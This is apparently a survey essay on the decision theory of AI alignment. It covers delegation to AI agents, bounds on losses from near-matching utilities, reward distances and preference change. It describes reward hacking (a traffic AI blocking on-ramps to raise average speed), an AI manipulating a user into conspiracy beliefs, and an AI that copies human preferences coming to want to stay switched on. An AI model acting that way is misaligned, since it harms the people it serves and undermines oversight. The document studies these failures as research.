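H will want the umbrella once H's probability of rain rises from 10% to above 20%. At 10%, the odds of rain are one to nine, and at 20% they are one to four. By Bayes' rule, a forecast of rain will change H's mind if it is more than 2.25 times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. To bring H to 90%, it would have to be 81 times as likely.

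This remedy resolves disagreements that come from different evidence, but not those that come from interpreting the same evidence differently. If H thinks the forecaster predicts rain too often, and that a rain forecast is only twice as likely before a wet day as before a dry one, H's probability of rain rises to about 18% and H still goes without. An A that trusts the forecaster completely would still be overriding H, whether or not H had seen the forecast.

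### Delegating before knowing what the AI believes

A person (H) often has to hand over a decision without knowing what the AI (A) believes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies when this is rational. In its model, each state of the world also specifies what A believes, so H is uncertain about A's beliefs and can learn about the world from them. If H delegates, A picks the option with the highest expected utility by its own beliefs and utilities. H "values" A if, for every decision under consideration, H expects delegating to be at least as good as any option H could pick alone.

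Suppose A shares H's utilities, and H thinks two states are equally likely. If the first is the true state, A is 80% sure of it. If the second is the true state, A is 90% sure of it. H faces a bet that wins 1 for naming the true state and loses 1 otherwise. H expects to break even by choosing alone, but expects to gain 1 by delegating, because A would name the true state every time.

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) say that H totally trusts A if, for every quantity X and threshold t, learning that A expects X to be at least t would lead H to expect X to be at least t too. When A and H have the same utilities, H values A for every possible decision if and only if H totally trusts A (Theorem 3.2 of Herrmann and colleagues, which comes from Dorst and colleagues).

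To see why trust is necessary, suppose that whenever A expects X to be at least 10, H would expect only 8. Now suppose A must choose between X and a sure amount just under 10. A takes X whenever it expects at least 10, which H considers a bad trade. Otherwise it takes the sure amount, provided that amount is close enough to 10. H would do better to take the sure amount every time, so H shouldn't delegate this decision.

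Total trust is very demanding. Dorst and colleagues note that if H totally trusts A and is sure that A knows its own opinions, H must be ready to adopt exactly those opinions on learning them.

### When the values may differ too

Herrmann and colleagues then allow A's utilities to differ from H's, with H uncertain about both A's beliefs and its utilities. Their Theorem 3.4 needs four assumptions:

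- *Clarity.* A is certain of its own beliefs and utilities.
- *Richness.* For any two acts and any event, there is a third act that gives the same outcomes as the first if the event happens and the same outcomes as the second if it doesn't.
- *Stochastic choice.* If A is indifferent between two acts, H can't be sure which it will pick.
- *Constant acts.* H strictly prefers some outcome to another, and for each of the two there is an act that gives it in every state.

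Under these assumptions, H values A if and only if, for every combination of beliefs and utilities A might have, A strictly prefers one act to another whenever H would do so on learning that combination.

This is the strict-preference condition again, but with the preferences H would have after learning about A in place of H's present ones. If the acts also include lotteries with known chances, the earlier proofs apply, so A's utilities must be a positive affine transform of H's, and its probabilities must be those H would adopt on learning what A believes and wants. Without such lotteries, the match need not be exact. For example, if the only decisions are which of two events to bet on, A might give rain a 60% chance where H would give it 90%, and both would still bet on rain.

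The main step of the proof shows that if A and H disagree in one situation, there is at least one decision that H shouldn't delegate. Suppose that with certain beliefs and utilities, A would choose g, but H, knowing that A had them, would prefer f. By richness, we can build two new acts, f′ and g′, that differ only if A has those beliefs and utilities, in which case f′ gives what f gives and g′ gives what g gives. By clarity, A knows whether it is in that case, so it chooses g′ when it is. H expects to do better by choosing f′, so H shouldn't delegate this decision. Stochastic choice makes A's preference strict, because an indifferent A might pick the wrong act.

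### A bet on rain

The condition is much weaker if H delegates only certain decisions. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, H thinks the chance of rain is 50% and will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price H doesn't yet know. A has H's utilities and puts the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. H considers A far too cautious, so H becomes certain of rain if A says 60% and certain of no rain if A says 40%.

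A buys the ticket whenever the price is below its own probability. We can work out H's expected gain at three prices:

| Price | H decides alone | A decides | H hears A's opinion, then decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.35 |
| $0.50 | $0 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| $0.90 | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |

Letting A decide is never worse than H deciding alone, at any ticket price. But H and A would disagree about some tickets. If a ticket costs $0.90 and A's probability is 60%, A refuses to buy it, but H would want to buy it after learning A's probability. H does best by asking for A's opinion and then deciding, but that isn't always possible when there are many decisions or they have to be made quickly.

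This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.4, because the available acts aren't rich. Suppose someone offered the ticket at $0.90 with a refund unless A's probability turned out to be 60%. H would expect to gain $0.05 by accepting, but A would refuse, so H shouldn't delegate that decision. Few people will ever face a bet that depends on the AI's own opinions. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to delegate every conceivable decision, but a weaker reason not to delegate a broad range of ordinary ones.

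### How much misalignment a decision can tolerate

For a particular kind of decision, H can weigh A's better information against its different aims. Herrmann and colleagues describe a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice can open it and take what's inside, or leave it and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can first rule out one of the two wrong values. With Alice's utilities, he would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob gets an extra 4 from opening the box half the time, and loses an extra 3 the other half. He therefore opens some boxes that he should leave and leaves some that he should open, and Alice's average falls to 1.92. She should decide for herself. (If Bob got the extra amount whether or not he opened the box, it would only change the constant b and do no harm.)

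If the extra amount were always less than 1 in either direction, the bias would never change Bob's decision here, and Alice would get the full benefit of his information. The same bias could still lead him to make a worse choice for her if the boxes were different.

A also affects which decisions arise, an effect Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to the same three plus two better ones. They have the same beliefs and utilities, and each faces one of their boxes at random. Alice averages about 0.67 and Bob 1.9, so she would gain by delegating to him even if he charged her a fee of 1. She could even gain by delegating to someone who wants to harm her, if his worst option for her is better than her own best. But wider reach can give A access to much worse options than H would ever face.

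Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating every decision requires nearly perfect alignment, while delegating particular kinds of decision can be rational even with an AI that is noticeably misaligned. They assume that H and A are both expected-utility maximisers, and argue that delegation would be harder still with systems whose aims are opaque. To delegate one kind of decision, H still needs to estimate A's accuracy, aims and reach. For small, repeated decisions, H can do this by delegating only some of them and comparing the results. This doesn't work for decisions that arise only once or where a single mistake would be too harmful.

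## When the AI agrees only approximately

No real AI will match its principal exactly. The utility function of the AI that slightly preferred red cars differed from H's by 0.01 at one outcome, and this could lower H's utility by at most 0.01. We now ask whether small disagreements always lead to small losses. As before, H and A both satisfy the vNM axioms.

### The stability theorem

We can relax the weak-preference condition by some amount ε, so that whenever H finds L at least as good as M, v(L) must be at least v(M) − ε. A may then prefer M, but by no more than ε.

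Leandro Nascimento studies the group version of this condition in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*. A planner meets it exactly when the planner's utility function lies within ε/2 of a weighted sum of the individual ones, with no negative weights. The theorem needs only a set of options that includes all their mixtures, and utility functions that average over mixtures as expected utility does. For one principal, it means that A meets the relaxed condition exactly when there are constants a ≥ 0 and b such that, for every outcome x,

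|v(x) − a·u(x) − b| ≤ ε/2.

One direction is easy. If the gap is at most ε/2 at every outcome, it is at most ε/2 for every lottery, because averaging can't increase the largest gap. So if u(L) ≥ u(M), then

v(L) ≥ a·u(L) + b − ε/2 ≥ a·u(M) + b − ε/2 ≥ v(M) − ε.

For the other direction, Nascimento uses the minimax theorem from game theory, but with one principal a picture is enough. As before, we plot expected v against expected u for every lottery. The points form a convex shape, and the relaxed condition makes it at most ε tall at every value of u, so raising its lower edge by ε puts that edge on or above the upper edge. Because the upper edge bends downwards and the lower edge bends upwards, a straight line fits between the upper edge and the raised lower edge. The shape then lies in a strip of height ε below that line, and the middle of the strip is a·u + b.

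If the strip slopes downwards, we can replace it with a level one. By the relaxed condition, no lottery to the right of A's favourite is more than ε lower than it. No lottery to the left is either, because the strip is higher there. So a level strip of height ε contains every lottery, and a = 0 works.

With finitely many outcomes, Nascimento also finds the exact distance from v to the nearest function of the form a·u + b with a ≥ 0. It is half the largest violation, meaning half the most by which A ever prefers a lottery that H finds no better. Take H's utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 for bad, middling and good, and the AI with utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1. The largest violation is between middling and an even chance of good or bad. H is indifferent between them, but A values middling at 0.9 and the coin flip at 0.5. So ε is 0.4, and the nearest transform is u + 0.2:

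| | bad | middling | good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| u + 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Gap | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

We can measure ε from A's choices. We mix some of the good outcome into the coin flip and the same share of the bad outcome into the middling outcome, then increase the share until A no longer prefers the second mixture. If v runs from 0 to 1, a share of ε/(1+ε) always offsets a violation of ε. For this AI, ε is 0.4, so the share is 0.4/1.4, or two sevenths.

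The relaxed indifference condition gives the same result, except that a can be negative. Relaxing the strict-preference condition works less well. The relaxed version requires only that v(L) be greater than v(M) − ε whenever H strictly prefers L to M. With finitely many outcomes this guarantees some positive a, but a can be as small as we like. Even an AI that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies the condition for every positive ε, because v(L) − v(M) is then zero, which is greater than −ε.

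### What a near match can cost

Suppose A picks its favourite option M from a menu on which H's favourite is L. Then v(M) ≥ v(L), and replacing v by a·u + b changes each side by at most ε/2. So

a·u(M) + ε/2 ≥ a·u(L) − ε/2,

and if a is positive, H loses at most ε/a:

u(L) − u(M) ≤ ε/a.

In the example, a is 1 and the bound is 0.4. No smaller bound would hold. If the menu contains middling and a gamble with just under a 90% chance of good (otherwise bad), A takes middling. H gets 0.5 instead of almost 0.9, so the loss is almost 0.4.

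The bound covers every possible menu. If we know which kinds of decision A will face, we can consider only the largest loss among those, which may be much smaller. This is one reason delegation in a fixed context can tolerate misalignment, as Herrmann and colleagues found.

We can also find H's largest possible loss directly by swapping u and v in the theorem. The relaxed condition is then that u(M) ≥ u(L) − δ whenever A finds M at least as good as L, so H never loses more than δ by letting A choose. By the theorem, this holds exactly when u lies within δ/2 of c·v + d for some c ≥ 0 and some d. Because δ is in H's units, we don't need to convert from A's units.

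Nascimento mentions a similar alternative for groups, in which the planner must follow the individuals only when each one's preference exceeds a threshold. The resulting bound depends on how different people's thresholds compare, which is a reason to measure violations on the planner's scale instead. With a single principal, no such comparison is needed, so H's scale seems the better choice.

### What a small ε can hide

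Dividing v by 1,000 doesn't change any of A's choices, but it reduces ε from 0.4 to 0.0004 and a from 1 to 0.001, so ε/a remains 0.4. A small ε is not evidence of alignment unless we also know a, or at least the range of v. If ε is as large as the range of v, the relaxed condition excludes nothing.

Even when ε is below that range, a may be too small for the bound to be useful. Suppose A's utilities for bad, middling and good are 0, 1 and 0.1, so it likes middling best. Then ε is 0.95 and the nearest transform has a = 0.1, which gives a bound of 9.5, although H has only 1 unit to lose. The nearest transform doesn't always give the best bound. With a = 2, the gap between v and a·u varies by 1.9, so the bound is 0.95. H can lose this much, because A is indifferent between good for sure, which is worth 1 to H, and a 10% chance of middling with bad otherwise, which is worth 0.05.

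Catastrophes cause a different problem. Suppose H's utility for disaster is −100, and A's utilities are:

| | disaster | bad | middling | good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u | −100 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| v | −100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two utilities never differ by more than 1, on a scale 101 units wide. So an ε of 2, about 2% of the scale, is enough, and with a = 1 H never loses more than 2 units. But bad and good are only 1 unit apart, and this AI gets every choice among the three everyday outcomes backwards, so it agrees with H almost entirely about avoiding disaster.

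A tester can catch this by recalculating ε for the everyday outcomes alone. ε is then 1, which is A's whole range on those outcomes. The tester still needs the full-scale ε to cover disaster.

### Finding an indifference point by halving

The calibration proof used exact indifferences, but a choice between two options only shows which one a person prefers. To find H's utility for middling, we can let H choose between middling and a 50% chance of good (otherwise bad). If H takes the gamble, the utility is below 0.5, so we offer a 25% chance next. Each choice halves the interval that contains the utility.

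If the true value is 0.3, H takes the gamble at 50%, refuses it at 25%, and takes it at 37.5% and 31.25%. After four questions we know the value is between 0.25 and 0.3125. The midpoint is 0.281, which is off by about 0.02.

After k questions the interval has width 1/2ᵏ, and its midpoint is off by at most half that. If we do this for every outcome and give A the midpoints as its utilities, the theorem applies with a = 1 and ε = 1/2ᵏ, so H never loses more than 1/2ᵏ of the distance between the best and worst outcomes. Ten questions per outcome bring this loss below 0.1%. We can also put the same questions to an AI that already exists. If its k answers all match H's, their indifference points are within 1/2ᵏ of each other, but no finite number of questions can show that they are equal.

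The number of questions we need depends on the reference outcomes. If we use gambles between good and disaster, H values bad the same as a 99.0% chance of good, and middling the same as a 99.5% chance. Narrowing a utility to an interval less than 1% as wide as the gap between bad and good then takes 14 questions, whereas gambles between good and bad take only 7. It is more efficient to compare everyday outcomes with each other and measure disaster separately.

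Halving also assumes that H never makes a mistake. If H wrongly refuses the first gamble, we search between 0.5 and 1, and correct answers from then on bring the estimate down towards 0.5 but never to 0.3. Repeating each question helps. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right 94% of the time. Repetition helps less close to the indifference point, where H's answers are nearly random, but a mistake there does little harm.

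### Scores for partial alignment

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) propose an alignment score between 0 and 1. They study several people who each delegate to their own AI agent, but the score compares one person with one agent. They normalize each utility function by subtracting its average over the outcomes and dividing the result by its size, so the choice of zero and unit doesn't affect the score. The score is 1 minus half the size of the difference between the two normalized functions. It is 1 exactly when the person and the agent have the same preferences, and 0 exactly when their preferences are opposite. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes scores 0.5.

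If size means ordinary Euclidean length, as in their experiments, the AI with utilities 0, 0.9 and 1 scores 0.79. Sourbut and colleagues also prove a bound on what the principals lose. With one principal and an AI that always picks its favourite, the loss is at most

4K × (size of u after subtracting its average) × (1 − score),

where K depends on how we measure size and can be 1 here. The bound is 0.61 in the example, compared with a true maximum of 0.4. If A doesn't manage to pick its favourite, a further term covers its own shortfall, so the bound separates poor alignment from poor ability. The AI that gets every everyday choice backwards scores 0.99, because disaster dominates the size of both utility functions.

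Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed similar distances between reward functions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why subtracting one reward from another doesn't work. A reward and 100 times that reward can be far apart, even though they rank all policies identically. Subtraction also puts a tiny reward close to its negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order. EPIC, an earlier distance, instead removes shaping bonuses, which cancel along any path, and then measures how well the remaining rewards correlate. A variant called DARD also uses information about which states follow which.

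STARC distances also remove differences in how a reward is spread over the possible next states, if the expected reward is the same. They then rescale the rewards and measure the gap between them. This gives two guarantees for any given environment. First, switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the proxy loses at most a constant times the distance, as a share of the true reward's range. Second, for some pair of policies, such a switch loses at least another, positive constant times the distance. So the worst-case loss is small exactly when the distance is, and any other distance with both guarantees agrees with STARC up to constant factors. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues show that EPIC has neither guarantee when we measure losses this way, though it has a weaker bound for optimal policies. Because the losses are shares of the range, a possible catastrophe can widen the range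 enough to make large everyday errors look small.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small simulated environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Estimating the distance is harder in continuous environments. For a simulated robot arm, two rewards that differed only by shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order.

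*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) compares rewards using a STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in reverse. It notes that almost all rewards lie near the middle of this range, so a proxy there is roughly unrelated to the true reward rather than half right.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that EPIC and DARD need samples of most possible moves. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and destination, but a robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The missing rewards distort the averages that EPIC and DARD use to remove shaping. STARC avoids some of these problems, but the versions that track losses best require estimates of long-run value,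 which can take nearly as much computation as training a policy. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a distance that is less affected by missing samples. In their experiments, it worked better for identifying rewards that came from the same agent.

All these distances compare a proxy with the true reward, but when the principal is a person, nobody has written the true reward down. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) uses the person's own rankings instead. Its score, which runs from −1 to 1, counts the pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, subtracts the pairs they rank in opposite ways, and adjusts for ties. In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the score made them 41% more likely to choose a reward that led to good behaviour.

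The score doesn't reflect how much is at stake in each pair. In their driving example, a safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, so a drive with a 10% chance of crashing is worth 4. A reward that ranks staying parked above the risky drive makes an error of 4 units, while one that ranks a crash above staying parked makes an error of 50. If everything else is in the right order, each reward gets five of the six pairs right and scores 0.67. If the person ranks only sure outcomes, the AI with utilities 0, 0.9 and 1 gets a perfect score.

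### Proxies that are good under ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* to any definition that limits the error everywhere, as the ε/2 bound does. They find that in many realistic cases a proxy is reasonable in ordinary situations but wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in unusual ones. They also consider exact unhackability too restrictive. Their definition starts from a base policy, such as the way people normally drive. A proxy is acceptable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

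In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. But when an AI controlled a few cars and maximised average speed, it used them to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely, while the cars stuck behind the AI's cars never got to work.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a new policy improves on the base policy. If gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

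true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the base policy's. If an option has probability 1/3 under the base policy and the new policy always takes it, χ² is 3 − 1 = 2.

Suppose the base policy gives bad, middling and good outcomes equally often, and the proxy v assigns them 0, 0.9 and 1. Then r is 0.91. A policy that always picks middling has a proxy gain of 0.59 and a penalty of 0.59, so the theorem's guaranteed gain is zero. H's actual gain is also zero, because H got 0.5 on average under the base policy and still gets 0.5. If the new policy always picks good, the guaranteed gain is 0.10 in units of u, and the actual gain is 0.5.

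The theorem gives a reason to train on the proxy minus a penalty for leaving the situations the base policy usually encounters. In the traffic simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −2,280. Training on the proxy alone reduced it to −57,380, while training with the best penalty raised it to −1,150, close to the −930 from training on the true reward. But the researchers could see the true reward when they compared penalties. A designer who can't see it also doesn't know r, which determines the strength of the penalty in the theorem.

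Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the earlier method's worst-case guarantee weak. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, find the worst one for a given policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. For the policy that always picks good, their bound raises the guaranteed gain from 0.100 to 0.104. This is the highest gain that can be guaranteed from the correlation alone, because a different principal whose utilities also had a correlation of 0.91 with v would gain exactly 0.104. In tests in five environments, their policies had better worst-case results than the earlier method's.

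Both guarantees apply only to policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes reaches. Liu and colleagues note that outside those situations, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be. If normal drivers never stop on an on-ramp, we can't use data about normal driving to learn how bad it is when an AI stops there.

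## Whether matching preferences is the same as serving the person

The theorem compares two rankings and makes no mention of alignment. To reach a conclusion about aligned AI, we need an argument like this one:

1. An aligned AI respects its principal's preferences, in the sense of the strict-preference condition.
2. The outcomes those preferences rank are the same outcomes for the AI as for the principal.
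3. Those preferences are the ones that count: they reflect what is good for the principal, and they belong to the right person at the right time.
4. Therefore an aligned AI has its principal's utility function, up to the choice of zero and unit.

The theorem shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises, which need their own support. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the resulting view "preference matching" and reject it for all but narrow systems. Many researchers take it for granted. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

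We'll set aside incomplete preferences and differing beliefs, which cause trouble of their own, and suppose that H has a definite u.

### Who drinks the coffee

A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee. As *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out, we don't want the robot to want coffee for itself. But if the outcomes are "I drink coffee" and "I go without", and the human, H, gives them utilities of 1 and 0, a robot with the same utilities matches H perfectly and still wants the last cup for itself when H wants it too.

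The problem is the word "I", which refers to H in one case and the robot in the other. A complete description of the outcome must include who gets the cup. H then assigns 1 to "H drinks the last cup" and 0 to "the robot takes the last cup", the robot does the opposite, and the strict-preference condition fails, as it should. A questionnaire can hide this difference, because H and the robot give the same answer to "Would you rather have coffee or go without?" even though they want different outcomes.

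If an AI copied H's preferences with itself in H's place, a copied desire for coffee would only be a nuisance. But H also wants to stay alive and to control H's own money, so the AI would want to stay switched on and to have money of its own, neither of which H asked for.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot a fixed objective, maximising the human's reward, and let it learn what that reward is. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1−θ, and only the human knows θ. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Ninety paperclips are worth 90θ and the mixed batch is worth 50, so paperclips are the best choice if θ is above 5/9. A robot that considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely makes the mixed batch. If θ is really 0.8, the human gets 50 instead of 72, so the robot has a reason to find out what the human likes.

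However, this objective is ambiguous, because "the human's reward" could mean reward according to the tastes H has now or whatever tastes H ends up with. The two are the same in the model because θ never changes, but real people's tastes do change, and an AI can influence them.

### Does the utility function measure how well a life goes?

Sen objects that Harsanyi never defines individual utility independently. This objection applies to the third premise, which makes a claim about welfare, but not to the one-person theorem, which makes no such claim.

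Critics of Harsanyi say that nothing in his theorem connects vNM utility with well-being, meaning how well someone's life goes. Weymark developed this criticism, and Greaves sets it out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* before defending Harsanyi.

To see what this means for one person, suppose that we can measure H's well-being separately, and that it is 0 for bad, 25 for middling and 100 for good. H's utilities are still 0, 0.5 and 1. Now offer a choice between middling for sure and a 40% chance of good (otherwise bad):

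| | Middling for sure | 40% chance of good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Expected well-being | 25 | 40 |

An AI that matches H's preferences takes the middling option, while one that maximises H's expected well-being takes the gamble. The theorem identifies which AI shares H's preferences, but it doesn't settle which one serves H better.

The two AIs would always agree if Bernoulli's hypothesis were true. The hypothesis is that one lottery is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as high. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that this looks implausible at first, because it makes a coin flip that either doubles or destroys your well-being just as good for you as keeping what you have. They suggest an indirect argument for it, which applies to groups. Harsanyi's theorem and a principle of impartiality together imply that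 everyone in the group must have the same attitude to risk in well-being, and risk neutrality is the natural candidate. The argument does not carry over to a single principal, because there is no one else whose attitude must match.

Greaves replies that the critics assume a scale that doesn't exist. On this account, "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, and defining it by vNM utility gives it one. Greaves compares well-being to the size of boxes. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" might mean twice the length or twice the volume. If Greaves is right, anyone who uses the figures 0, 25 and 100 has to explain where they came from.

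One way to produce such figures is to compare lengths of time. If H considers four years in the middling state as good as one year in the good state, middling is worth 25 on a scale where good is worth 100. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe this method and point out that it assumes well-being adds up over time. Another method counts the smallest noticeable steps in pleasure and assumes that only pleasure matters. In a third, H compares improvements. If going from bad to middling is as good as going from middling to good, then middling is halfway between them. These methods can give different answers, and none is clearly right, which supports Greaves.

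In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) grants that a defence by Broome and Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he thinks it gives no compelling ethical reason to adopt the vNM scale. He also objects that another defence by Broome needs information about strength of preference, which the vNM axioms don't provide.

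Much of this dispute makes no difference to an AI with one principal. If H's ranking of lotteries matches what is better for H, then A should follow that ranking whatever scale we use to measure well-being. The scale matters when A has to weigh H's well-being against someone else's, or when somebody wants to replace H's attitude to risk with risk neutrality.

It's a bigger problem if H's ranking doesn't match what is better for H. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from preferences all things considered, which also take account of morality and other people. A parent considering only their own welfare might rank a holiday above paying a child's tuition, but reverse that ranking all things considered. An AI that matched one of this parent's two utility functions would fail to match the other. The preferences that developers collect may be neither kind, since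 annotators often judge how well a response follows instructions rather than how it affects anyone's life.

Greaves applies Harsanyi's theorem to what is better for people rather than to what they prefer. With one principal, v on this version measures H's good, so the gap between matching v and serving H disappears. But H's choices are then only evidence about H's good, and A could overrule H for H's own benefit.

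### When the person changes

Suppose A has H's present utility function and will keep it. Next year H will choose between bad, middling and good, and there is a 50% chance that H will by then rank them in the reverse order. Leaving the choice to H has an expected utility of 0.5 by H's present utility function, because H is equally likely to choose good or bad. A would therefore rather commit H today to a gamble with a 60% chance of good. A would also give up almost 0.5 units of utility to prevent the change in H's preferences, if it could.

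Even today, H might not want an AI that opposes changes to H's preferences. If outcomes are complete histories, u also ranks the histories in which H's preferences change. Someone who wants the freedom to change their mind will rank some of those histories highly, and an AI that matches u will too. So an AI that opposes change may have the wrong u, perhaps because its designers asked H only about the outcomes bad, middling and good. Even if the AI has the right u, next year's H may disagree with today's H about which changes were welcome.

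*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can influence what people want. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100, but would rate it at 100 once he believed them. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so it converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

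The example illustrates a more general result. Suppose a person has two possible sets of preferences and the AI can switch them permanently from one to the other. If the AI can get a higher average rating after the switch than it could without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the switch, because the loss from changing the person occurs only once while the gain grows with time.

An AI that follows Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone unless he is already a believer when it starts. In that case, it keeps him one, and converts him again if he recovers. Initial preferences can even give an AI a reason to cause a change. Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that follows his initial preferences talks him into becoming one and keeps him at it, however unhappy he becomes.

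Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets, including these six:

| What the AI follows | Main cost |
| --- | --- |
| H's initial preferences | Can entrench them, or make the later H miserable |
| H's preferences at each moment | Rewards making H easier to please |
| H's final preferences | Ignores earlier objections, so it rewards manipulation even more |
| The preferences H would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping H develop better ones |
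| One privileged set, such as H's informed preferences | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Only what every possible H finds at least as good as the AI doing nothing | May require the AI to do nothing |

The last target allows nothing in Bob's case, because Bob as he is now objects to being shown conspiracy theories. Making the AI short-sighted doesn't reliably help either. It stops the AI from pursuing slow conversions, but it encourages clickbait, which pleases people immediately but loses their trust later.

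Informed preferences seem the best choice when people's preferences change because they learn something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept them in that case, but point out that preferences also change through drift or because people decide to live differently, and the later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies judgments about who should receive a kidney, similarly concludes that the right target depends on why people's judgments changed. If they thought harder, their later answers should count for more. If they haven't yet formed a view, a developer should keep asking before aligning an AI with any of their answers.

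We might instead treat H's successive selves as a group and require A to respect whatever they all agree on. Harsanyi's theorem for groups then gives a weighted sum, v = a₀u₀ + a₁u₁ + b, where u₀ is the present H's utility function and u₁ is the later H's. Somebody would again have to choose the weights. A can also influence which later self comes to exist, whereas the planner in Harsanyi's theorem takes the members of the group as given.

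An AI can bring about v = a·u + b by learning what H wants or by changing what H wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that we cannot tell from people's satisfaction whether a system respects their agency or shapes their desires. To tell which happened, we have to look at how the two utility functions came to match.

### What authority preferences have

Even if H's preferences are stable and well informed, we can ask why A should follow them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators' judgments can play in training. They can extend the designers' judgments, provide evidence about some fact, or carry an authority of their own. The same distinction applies to H's preferences. If they have authority, A should follow them because they are H's, but if they are only evidence of what is good for H, A has a reason to depart from them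 whenever it has better evidence.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target and propose that an AI should meet the standards appropriate to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the standards we'd expect a good human assistant to meet. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows exactly what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It puts the person's deeper values ahead of momentary requests, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help someone who is angry and wants to hurt somebody.

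They argue that developers already do something like this. Annotators who rate responses for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness are applying standards, not reporting what they personally want. The preference data are used to teach the model those standards.

An assistant that refuses to help H hurt somebody violates the strict-preference condition, since H wants the help. So under the proposal, an aligned AI does not always respect its principal's preferences, and the first premise of the argument for preference matching is false. That seems right for requests that harm others. When a request affects only H, a good assistant will mostly do what H wants, so the two approaches will usually lead to the same action.

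The way a designer builds in the refusal affects how closely A's preferences match H's. If the designer lowers v for outcomes in which others come to harm, A's preferences also differ from H's over small risks of harm, as with the electricity penalty. If the standard instead limits which options A may carry out, A can still rank the permitted options exactly as H does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences, so preference matching could remain part of the role. But they leave the standards for society to decide, and people still have to agree on them.

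### Aligned with whom?

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) objects to the idea of a single principal. An AI affects the company that makes it, its users and people who never use it, and it can be well aligned with some and badly with others. LaCroix therefore asks whether an AI is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and treats this as a matter for institutions as well as engineers.

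The theorem supports part of this view. Suppose the AI's utility function v is a positive affine transform of both u₁ and u₂, the utility functions of two people. Then u₁ is also a positive affine transform of u₂, so the two people have the same preferences. If they disagree about even one pair of lotteries, no AI can match both completely.

LaCroix's example is software that police use to predict where crime will happen. It learns from arrest records, which reflect where police have been as well as where crime occurs. Heavily policed areas therefore look more dangerous, and the software sends more police to them. A police department might be satisfied with the result while residents are not, and residents have the least power to correct it. Choosing the department as principal would settle whose utility function to match without showing that the department was the right choice.

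LaCroix also argues that alignment gets harder as systems become more general and affect more people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an easier case because it has a precise objective and few people have competing interests in it. LaCroix concludes that complete alignment, with every relevant person and in every respect, is incoherent for sufficiently complex systems. This doesn't show that complete alignment with one person is incoherent. For a person with vNM preferences, the theorem gives an exact standard for it, even if no real AI meets that standard.

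### A defence of preference-based methods

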